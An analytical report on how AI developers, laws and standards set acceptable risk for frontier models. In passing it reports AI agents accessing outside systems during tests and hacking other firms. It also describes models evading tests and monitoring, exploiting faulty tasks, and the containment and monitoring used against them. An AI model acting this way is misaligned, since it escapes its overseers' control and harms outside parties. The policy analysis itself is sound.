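There is still a good argument for judging a model by its marginal risk, because a company deciding whether to release it can change only the risk that the release adds. If attackers can already download an equally helpful model, refusing to answer their questions may prevent no attacks, and it hinders students and researchers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* accepts this reasoning for open-weight models that only copy cheap, widely available abilities. A limit on a model's total risk can even do harm. In the table above, the new model helps attackers slightly less than the rival's does. If it drove the rival's model off the market, attackers' chance of success would fall from 11% to 10%, but such a limit might block its release.

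Differences in risk are also easier to measure than total risk. The number of attackers and the strength of public defences may be about the same with or without the new model, so a comparison can often leave them out. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, similarly propose that organisations assess the difference between an existing process and the AI that would replace it when they cannot establish how often either one is right. This approach has the same weakness as GAMAB, since the existing process may not be safe either. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, observe that many of the systems used for comparison were never formally certified.

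How well this defence works depends on the type of harm. Williams and colleagues argue that a company could lower its safeguards to a rival's level without adding to the risk of misuse only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, since attackers can do more harm by combining models with different strengths.

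The defence is even weaker for accidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice, it harms more people as it gains users, whatever rival chatbots do. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster through loss of control, the chance that at least one of them does is almost 2%.

Marginal figures can be badly misleading when the risks are large. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs*, one participant imagines three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a catastrophe. With two developers, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 96%, and the third raises it to 99.2%, so any of the three could truthfully claim to add only 3.2 percentage points. The post itself objects that reasoning about marginal risk undermines cooperation, because developers ought to agree that none of them will build a system with an unacceptable risk.

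Marginal risk is most useful for deciding whether a particular safeguard would reduce risk. That calculation should include rivals' open-weight models, since nobody can recall them. But a company that relies on marginal risk alone has no point at which it must stop, so it also needs a limit measured from a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

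### Grades such as "very low"

Raman and colleagues want thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model has crossed one. A grade such as "very low" is not specific enough unless it is defined. One reviewer might take it to mean a yearly chance of one in a thousand and another one in a million, and both could approve the same report.

Grades are also the easiest form to game, because a developer can keep the same word while the risk behind it grows. Unless the policy specifies the grade at which a release must stop, the developer can move from "very low" to "low" without consequence.

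Grades let a reviewer consider evidence that is hard to quantify, and they avoid false precision. A developer can keep some of that benefit while defining the grades. Raman and colleagues suggest scales with bands such as 0–10 deaths and 11–100 deaths, and Caputo and colleagues propose tiers that attach a response to each level of expected harm. A grade defined by likelihood and severity is a risk threshold with wide bands, so it needs the same kinds of estimates, but they can be less precise.

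### What measurement cannot settle

Even perfect risk estimates would leave some choices open, such as how to weigh harms against benefits. Suppose a model would help doctors save 500 lives a year but carries a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of an event that kills a million people. The expected loss is 100 lives a year, so counting expected lives favours release. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is worse than the same number of separate deaths could still oppose release without making a factual mistake. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed method for monitoring AI risk, defines risk as expected harm, which can reflect that view only if the measure of harm gives disasters extra weight.

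Raman and colleagues hold that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, but they want regulators to give guidance on trade-offs for risks below that level. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions that involve great uncertainty and harms nobody can price. One alternative they describe is robust decision-making, which climate and disaster planners use to test each option against many plausible futures. Its suitability for frontier AI is largely untested.

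Safeguards also have drawbacks. A strict filter on biology questions might stop an attacker but also delay a vaccine researcher. A company can measure how often the filter blocks attackers and researchers, but those figures alone don't determine how many delayed researchers are worth one blocked attacker. Even a company that accepts a very strict limit may have to choose between an expensive safeguard and a cheaper one that refuses more legitimate requests.

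Whoever sets a risk tolerance must also choose how cautious to be under uncertainty. Suppose a study estimates that a model raises attackers' success by 15 points, with a plausible range of 5 to 30, and the limit is 25. The model passes if the limit applies to the average estimate but fails if it applies to the upper end of the range. Raman and colleagues present both tests as options and suggest a larger study when the range overlaps the limit. Someone must still decide whether the model can be released before that study is finished. Waiting would delay the company's release, while going ahead could expose the public to a risk above the limit.

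A total can also hide who bears the risk. A hundred expected deaths spread across a model's users are different from a hundred in one city whose residents never used it. Raman and colleagues note that infrastructure damage that a rich country could afford may be catastrophic elsewhere. British nuclear regulators limit the risk to any one person as well as the risk of large accidents, and an AI tolerance could do the same. But that would require estimating the risk to particular groups, who may live far from the developer and gain little from its product.

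Finally, risks that are acceptable individually may be unacceptable in total. Koessler and colleagues give the example of rocket launches, where a limit on the risk from each launch does not limit the yearly risk, which grows with the number of launches. Similarly, if five AI companies each had four models, and each model could cause a catastrophe in three ways, there would be 60 risks. If each risk were independent and had a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 0.6% a year, or nearly 6% over a decade.

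The regulators who certified Concorde faced a similar problem and divided the total allowable risk among an assumed 100 failure conditions. *CENTRY* proposes a "risk budget" that limits how much risk each component of an AI system may contribute. A budget for the whole industry would be harder to keep, because the number of companies and models keeps changing. To hold the total in this example to 1 in 10,000 a year, each of the 60 risks could be no more than 1 in 600,000, and that limit would have to fall whenever another company released a model.

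## What risk tolerances have AI developers set?

None of the leading AI developers compared below has published what likelihood of catastrophe it would accept. Their frontier safety frameworks share a basic design, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found in several early examples. The developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities, usually during training and before and after release. It adds safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, and it halts development or deployment if the safeguards are not good enough. Deciding whether they are good enough requires a risk tolerance.

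The OpenAI row in this table describes OpenAI's 2026 framework. The other rows are based on *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, in which the research organisation SaferAI examined policies from 2025.

| Developer | What triggers action | What counts as acceptable | Likelihood of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model reaches a new risk tier, or OpenAI cannot rule that out | Whatever risk OpenAI judges acceptable once safeguards are in place | None |
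| Anthropic (policy replaced in February 2026) | A model reaches a capability threshold | Attackers are "highly unlikely" to get consistent, seriously dangerous help | None for the harm itself |
| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a "critical capability level" | Undefined, beyond a reference to "heightened risk of severe harm" | None |
| Meta | A model would "uniquely enable" a listed catastrophe | Safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate levels" | None |
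| xAI | xAI finds a risk "material and unjustifiable" | Undefined, though xAI names the size of the harms it wants to prevent | None |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | No published framework | No published framework | None |

Three other Chinese developers (Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI) promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, but had not done so when SaferAI made its assessment. They may have internal rules, but outsiders cannot check models against unpublished rules.

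When developers do give numbers, the numbers mostly describe the size of a harm or the strength of a capability. xAI's framework refers to more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. A model reaches OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Neither threshold limits the probability of a disaster.

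Two smaller developers come closer to stating likelihoods. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, rates the likelihood and severity of various harms from "low" to "very high". The chipmaker NVIDIA multiplies scores for likelihood, severity and "observability". But SaferAI found that neither company applies its ratings to step-by-step accounts of how a catastrophe could happen.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

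OpenAI has two frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own policy on severe risks and covers three areas of capability. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. When it published the second framework in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach.

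The two documents define serious harm very differently. In the Preparedness Framework, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The governance framework covers a model that materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. A cyberattack on hospitals that killed 200 people would meet only the second definition. OpenAI acknowledges that the definitions may differ because it wrote one of them to meet legal requirements.

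The governance framework sets out three tiers of capability for each of three dangers:

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Gives help similar to public resources, or material technical help with known methods | Removes bottlenecks that stop small groups from attacking at scale | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems by itself, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack |
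| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Offers little beyond a search engine, or minor help to experts | Gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat without human help |
| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks, but below expert level, and deceives only when heavily prompted | Works at about expert level and can reliably evade many kinds of tests and monitoring | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably detect an escape from human control |

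OpenAI measures the second tier for weapons against the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline avoids the drift described in the previous section, in which each model makes the next one look less dangerous by comparison. As ordinary tools improve, though, a model could far exceed the 2021 baseline while giving an attacker little beyond what those tools already provide.

The tiers for loss of control are harder to use. A model in the second tier can evade a variety of evaluation methods, so a developer that relies on those methods might place it in the first. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, such as running influence operations, and thinks monitoring after release may handle that danger better than testing beforehand. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company had stopped treating mass manipulation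 as a critical risk the year before.

The tiers describe what a model can do, so OpenAI still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It considers the scale and probability of harm and whether the safeguards are sufficient for the level of risk. If the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", OpenAI will not deploy the model until further safeguards reduce it. The framework describes the evidence OpenAI considers, but it gives no figure for an acceptable level of risk, does not list the safeguards each tier requires, and does not specify what result would make OpenAI refuse to release a model.

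OpenAI also relies on what it calls "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. The advantage over a fixed pass mark is that experts who examine the transcripts may notice that a model passed an automated test because the questions resembled its training data, or failed because the testers gave it poor tools. The disadvantage is that two careful groups could both follow the framework and reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

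OpenAI writes down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that conclusion. It also decides at least every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models. Even without a numerical limit, a reviewer who saw the written justification could criticise its particular assumptions.

### When a threshold cannot be ruled out

OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold without direct evidence that it had, because the company could not rule it out. This effectively reverses the usual burden of proof, so the model gets extra safeguards until tests show that it is not dangerous.

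This guards against tests that fail to draw out a model's full abilities. OpenAI therefore treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

However, a company can "rule out" a threshold only to some degree of confidence. Suppose OpenAI's experts think there is a 3% chance that a new model has reached the third tier for biological weapons. The company has ruled the tier out if it requires 95% confidence, but not if it requires 99%, in which case the model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI has not published the confidence it requires. It also describes the practice as an example of past caution, so the company may not follow it every time.

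In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. "Critical" is the highest capability level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached this level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Because OpenAI acted before it was sure, it had more than three extra weeks to tighten its security.

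### The pause of August 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes what the company did in the meantime. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained smaller models, tested its safeguards and looked for more evidence that its models behaved as intended.

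Astra's abilities were one reason, and the other was an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed outside systems during internal cybersecurity tests. A framework that focuses on release would have missed this danger, because the model accessed those systems before it was available to customers.

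OpenAI made several changes:

- It isolated risky work so that breaking into one program would not by itself give a model access to the internet or to other internal networks.
- It extended automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as its Sol model. Astra is monitored whenever it uses tools.
- When the monitoring system raises a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

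The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, which suggests that OpenAI took the danger seriously. But a company can devote substantial resources to safeguards without knowing whether they are sufficient. OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment" before it started its largest run, but did not say how much would be enough. Its vice president of research, Amelia Glaese, told reporters that the company's requirements vary with the level of risk it sees, but that does not specify the most risk it would accept.

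SaferAI reports that OpenAI's 2025 framework committed the company to "halt further development" when a model reached a critical threshold. In this episode, OpenAI stopped some work and moved the rest to more secure systems. Many of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still on hold on 18 August, but others continued because they met the new security requirements.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether those requirements were strict enough, which is hard to judge from the framework. SaferAI had found that OpenAI described in some detail the security needed for "High" models but not for "Critical" ones. So the company was working out much of the standard while deciding whether Astra met it. A developer in that position knows how much each extra requirement would delay its model, which makes it harder to set the standard impartially.

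Anthropic reached a different conclusion about its own models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Both decisions could be right, since the companies have different models and safeguards. But neither company had published a maximum acceptable risk, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies disagreed about how large the risk was or how much risk to accept.

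### What will replace the Preparedness Framework?

OpenAI said in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards throughout training and deployment. eWeek reported that the company considered the original framework, mostly written in December 2023, out of date for models that can hack by themselves. On 28 September, OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's layers of protection: alignment, isolated test environments, safeguards that block harmful use, and monitoring.

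One reason to revise the governance framework is that its highest tier for cyberattacks, the third, already closely matches the description of Astra. If OpenAI's next model is twice as good at hacking, it will be in the same tier and won't trigger any new requirements. A risk threshold would avoid this problem. For instance, a limit of one major attack in 1,000 years would require stronger safeguards for each more dangerous model, even one far beyond the top tier.

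The revision could also address an older complaint. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a web forum critique of the 2025 version, praised the framework for covering misaligned models used inside the company and for explaining more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together. But it objected that the safeguards sections generally omit how much assurance OpenAI needs that the safeguards work, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, but a company can add many such requirements without defining "sufficiently".

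### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI's guidelines, published in September, cover the decision to start or continue a training run. The company thinks structured safety documents should be mandatory before any further reinforcement learning on frontier models. The fullest account of the procedure is 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on a Chinese financial news site. It describes a document that covers three kinds of protection.

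The first is alignment training. Staff and AI agents check the training data and repair faulty tasks that a model could exploit for undeserved rewards. They also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour when it does. The second is containment, which includes repeated attempts to break out of the isolated environment and records that nobody can alter. The third is monitoring that catches known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The automatic pause is stricter than the August rule, which relied on staff to stop the activity.

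After the team writes its safety case, someone else looks for holes in the argument, independently assesses the risk, and writes a dissenting report. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run immediately.

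These rules address some familiar weaknesses of safety cases. The Nimrod's safety case failed partly because everyone assumed that the aircraft was safe, and a dissenting report gives at least one person the job of assuming the opposite. The veto makes it harder for a majority to overrule a single worried reviewer. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants to make senior leaders answerable for the safety case in their performance reviews, which would give them a personal reason to take it seriously. However, everyone with a veto works for OpenAI and shares its interest in finishing the run. Auditors and internal oversight bodies get access to the safety case, but 卜 does not mention a veto for them.

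In both accounts, the guidelines specify who can stop a run but not the level of risk at which they should stop it. Suppose three reviewers accept an estimate that a run has a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing a disaster. Two would privately tolerate 1 in 10,000, but the third would tolerate only 1 in 100,000 and vetoes the run. If a colleague who tolerates 1 in 10,000 replaces the third reviewer, the run goes ahead with the same safeguards and estimate, and the company's risk tolerance has become ten times looser without anyone deciding to change it.

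With a stated limit, the reviewers would be answering the same question, and the dissenter would know what the safety case had to prove. They would still need judgment, because they could disagree about the estimate.

When OpenAI published the guidelines, it was putting them into effect and expected to change them. 凤凰网 reports that the company had just paused training of its latest models, after a growing number of reports of AI agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly. The Otago Daily Times reported a cancelled release at about the same time (*OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, 2026). OpenAI is evidently willing to stop some work on safety grounds, even without a published limit.

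### Anthropic's policy

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, tied capability thresholds to "AI Safety Levels", sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. Of the 12 policies SaferAI examined, it was the only one to specify how often to repeat tests in terms of both elapsed time and added computing power, so a sudden increase in training compute would bring the next test forward.

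Anthropic's standard for the third level was that attackers with realistic resources should be "highly unlikely" to get consistent help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. This comes close to stating a likelihood, but only of attackers getting past the safeguards. The chance of a catastrophe also depends on how many people try and what they do with the help. "Highly unlikely" is also as open to interpretation as a grade such as "very low". Anthropic had not yet defined a standard for safeguards against misuse at the fourth level.

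Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing the training of more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Under an exception, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because the extra risk "attributable to us would be small". OpenAI's framework had a comparable clause. Such exceptions mean that a competitor's decision can change what a company considers acceptable without any change to the text of its policy.

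Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with a third version in February 2026. It now publishes risk reports on its models and has committed to systematic "alignment assessments" of how its Claude models tend to behave. In these assessments, it compares a model's behaviour with the spirit of Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. It also checks its methods on models it has deliberately made misaligned, which is useful because a method that misses a known problem may also miss an unknown one. But "in line with the spirit" of a document is a qualitative standard that two assessors could apply differently.

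### Do thresholds move as models approach them?

SaferAI found that some developers had weakened their commitments when revising their frameworks, without clearly explaining why. For example, a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, omitted the draft's thresholds.

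The sequence does not prove that xAI removed the thresholds because Grok 4 had crossed them. xAI may have decided that the tests were poor measures of real danger. Whatever the reason, a threshold provides no protection if the developer removes it once a model crosses it.

Developers sometimes have good reasons to change a threshold. They set many of them before they had seen a model with the ability in question, and a test that looked demanding in 2023 might turn out to measure textbook knowledge that doesn't help attackers. If a company could never correct such a mistake, it would have to restrict harmless models or write vaguer thresholds from the start. OpenAI gives a different reason for revising its framework, which is to add protections for dangers that the old text did not cover.

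A record of changes makes it easier to tell whether a company changed a threshold to correct a mistake or because the old one was inconvenient. OpenAI has promised to publish material changes to its governance framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. It would help even more if companies justified a looser threshold before they knew how their next model would score. Stating a risk tolerance would also help. If a company raised a capability threshold but kept its limit at one major attack in 1,000 years, it would have to explain why a model at the new threshold was no more likely to cause an attack than it had previously thought a model at the old threshold was.

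### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

SaferAI scored 12 developers' frameworks on 65 criteria it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. One researcher scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, and two others reviewed the scores for consistency.

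| Developer | Score for setting a risk tolerance | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 22% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 16% | 33% |
| xAI | 13% | 16% |
| Magic | 9% | 11% |
| Anthropic | 7% | 34% |
| G42 | 7% | 24% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 7% | 18% |
| Google DeepMind | 4% | 20% |
| NVIDIA | 3% | 16% |
| Naver | 3% | 10% |
| Cohere | 3% | 8% |

The scores in the first column are so low partly because of how SaferAI calculated them. Four fifths of the score depends on the tolerance itself, in three equal parts: whether the company describes it in words, whether it attaches a probability to a described scenario, and whether it gives numbers for both probability and severity. The remaining fifth depends on how the company chose the tolerance, for example by consulting the public or regulators. OpenAI got 50%, 10% and 0% on the three parts, an average of 20%, and 0% for how it chose its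 tolerance, so its score was four fifths of 20%, or 16%.

A company that described its tolerance perfectly in words and had a perfect process for choosing it, but gave no probabilities, would therefore score only 47%, which will seem harsh to anyone who thinks such probabilities are too unreliable to publish. The actual scores are far below 47%, so missing probabilities only partly explain them. Meta came first because it listed the catastrophes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. Google DeepMind got 10% for its description because it did not define "severe harm". It also expressly declined to set criteria for acceptable risk from misalignment.

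A framework can score low for risk tolerance but do well in other respects. Google DeepMind did best at specifying how strong its safeguards should be, partly because it linked its capability levels to security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic scored highest overall but got only 7% for risk tolerance. Its framework was relatively specific about tests and responsibilities, which a company can describe without deciding how much risk to accept.

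A developer that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54% overall, about three times the median, but only 23% for setting a risk tolerance. SaferAI accepts that low scores may be natural in such a young field. That excuses the missing probabilities more than the lack of consultation, because consulting outsiders requires no advance in the science of risk. Google DeepMind was the only company to score above zero for seeking outside guidance on its tolerance, with 10%.

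The scores have limits. SaferAI assessed what companies wrote, so a careful company with a short document could score worse than a careless one with a long document. A written commitment is also worth little if the company ignores it. xAI promised in its framework to share its evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. SaferAI gave credit for having a threshold even if the threshold was too high to catch a dangerous model. It also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall.

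## What do laws and standards require?

None of the main laws and standards for frontier AI sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. Most call for the developer to choose a limit or explain how it decides, and some then require it to follow what it wrote.

| Instrument | Legal force | What it fixes | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Voluntary | The company must name a threshold and stay below it | Where the threshold lies |
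| EU Code of Practice (2025) | A voluntary way to comply with a binding law | How to judge risk, including the use of a safety margin | The acceptable level and the size of the margin |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Binding | Which harms count as catastrophic | How probable those harms may be |
| ISO and NIST standards | Voluntary | The steps of risk management | The criteria for accepting a risk |

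### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the UK and South Korea, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, made a joint promise about severe risks. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company would publish a framework explaining when it would consider a severe risk "intolerable". If safeguards could not keep the risk below that threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

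The promise is strict, but each company chooses its own threshold. A company could keep the promise whether it set the threshold at a 1 in 10 chance of a million deaths or a 1 in 10 million chance of ten deaths. The companies also agreed to take advice on their thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate", which leaves the companies to judge when advice is appropriate.

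The next day, 27 nations and the EU agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, said companies would decide which risks were too high for release, while countries would work out where risks become "severe". A severe risk could still be tolerable once safeguards were in place, so even complete government thresholds would not have determined when a company must stop.

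The countries named two abilities that could pose severe risks: giving meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. They attached no numbers to either and planned to discuss proposals before a summit in France in early 2025, but no shared thresholds have followed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that international meetings have since turned from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption.

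### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but it does not specify how low those risks must be. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the most detailed rules that any government has endorsed for deciding whether frontier AI risks are acceptable. The independent experts who led the drafting expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

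A company that signs may develop, sell or use a model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". The company makes that determination itself, but the Code prescribes how. For each risk, the company must:

- define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached
- describe how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable
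- justify why using them in this way ensures that the risk is acceptable

The company may add risk estimates to its tiers. In effect, the Code requires capability thresholds for the main dangers but leaves risk thresholds optional.

The rule about an unreached tier requires a company to always have a threshold that its models have not reached. If OpenAI's Astra has reached the top tier for cyberattacks in the company's governance framework, as the model's abilities suggest, OpenAI needs to add a higher one. However, the rule does not require a company to stop at any tier. A company could add a new tier each time a model reached the top one and continue, provided it could justify the risk each time.

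The Code also requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of each harm. The estimate may be a single grade such as "moderate" or "critical", a pair of grades such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", or a percentage range for probability and a range in euros for severity.

So the limit and the estimate can be in different units. Suppose a company's tier refers to guiding a novice through the production of a known pathogen, and its risk estimate is "moderate". A reader has to rely on the company's justification to learn whether a moderate risk is acceptable and how close the model is to the tier. Checking would be much easier if the company wrote both the limit and the estimate as yearly probabilities, but the Code treats the two approaches as equally valid.

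A company must also decide whether a model's overall risk is acceptable, so it cannot approve risks separately and ignore their sum. But because each company judges its own models, this requirement does not limit the total risk across companies.

The justification goes into a report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The company must describe its safety margins, the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold, and how it made the decision. This comes close to requiring a safety case, although the Code does not use the term. The Code also requires companies to explain every change to their frameworks, and SaferAI found that some had failed to do so.

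### The safety margin

A safety margin is a gap between estimated and acceptable risk that allows for error and change. The Code requires one that is "appropriate for the systemic risk" and takes three kinds of uncertainty into account:

- The danger itself may change, for instance because the model becomes more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, perhaps because testers did not draw out the model's full abilities or because similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past.
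- Safeguards may fail because someone circumvents, disables or subverts them.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly changes after release and errors in testing can use up a safety margin. A company accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of a major attack each year and estimates the chance at 1 in 100,000, an apparent tenfold margin. Better tools might double the risk after release, and if testers missed some of the model's abilities, the true risk might be double that. The estimate also assumes that filters stop 90% of harmful requests. If attackers adapt and the filters stop only 80%, twice as many requests get through and the risk doubles again, to 1 in 12,500, just inside the limit. If the filters stopped only 50%, the risk would be 1 in 5,000, twice the limit.

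Both versions consider all three uncertainties, and the Code does not specify how pessimistic to be about each. The size of a margin is even harder to judge when the limit is a capability. A company might set its limit at two difficult laboratory steps when it thinks the danger begins at three, but those numbers don't show whether the gap covers a twofold or a hundredfold error in the risk.

The requirement is still useful because a company that tests a model once and finds it just below a threshold cannot declare the risk acceptable on that basis alone. It has to write down how wrong its estimate might be. If it allows for a twofold error when its last assessment was wrong by a factor of five, the AI Office can ask why it chose the smaller margin.

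### Who has signed the Code, and who enforces it?

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta are not on the list. Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU’s AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes Meta's Joel Kaplan, who objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

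Companies that refuse to sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance in some other way. They could argue for a method of judging risk without tiers or an explicit safety margin, but they would have to persuade the AI Office that it was adequate.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, the office can demand information and access to a model, require measures to reduce risk, and make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The office prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers when those are not enough.

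The AI Office has started to use its powers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of the most advanced models. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other firms, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches.

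Cases like these could eventually clarify what "acceptable" means. If the AI Office ordered one company to strengthen its safeguards and accepted another company's similar model, others could infer roughly how much risk the office allows. But a company can defend itself more easily when the law sets no numerical limit, because the office would have to show that the company's criteria or safety margin were inappropriate, and experts may disagree about both.

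The office also needs people who can assess these arguments. After finishing the chapter, the experts who led its drafting recommended expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a later report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

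### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places extra duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident involving one of several listed behaviours by the model. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* summarises these as help with weapons of mass destruction, crimes that the model commits autonomously, and loss of control.

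The definition is fairly exact about severity. An attack that seriously injures 60 people counts even if nobody dies. Ten separate poisonings that injure 20 people each harm more than three times as many people, but they do not count because no single incident reaches the limit. The harm from a model that gradually made millions of users more anxious would not count either.

The definition addresses likelihood only with the words "foreseeable and material". One company might set the threshold for a material risk at a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, while another might set it at 1 in a million. By contrast, the British nuclear limit on large accidents specifies both a death toll of 100 and a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000.

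The definition also doesn't set a level of risk at which a company must stop. It identifies the dangers that a large developer must address in a published framework describing how it "approaches" assessing and reducing them. The developer must also publish summaries of its assessments. For risks from models it uses internally, it must send summaries to the California Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The state therefore learns about dangers that customers never see, but the law sets no numerical threshold for judging them.

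### How detailed should a framework be?

SB 53 makes companies legally answerable for their own commitments, which gives them a reason to keep those commitments vague. Suppose one company promises to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 10,000, and another promises to keep risk at "acceptable levels". If both companies' internal estimates rise to 1 in 5,000, the first has broken its promise, but the second can say that this is still acceptable. A cautious lawyer would therefore recommend the vaguer wording even to a company with excellent safeguards.

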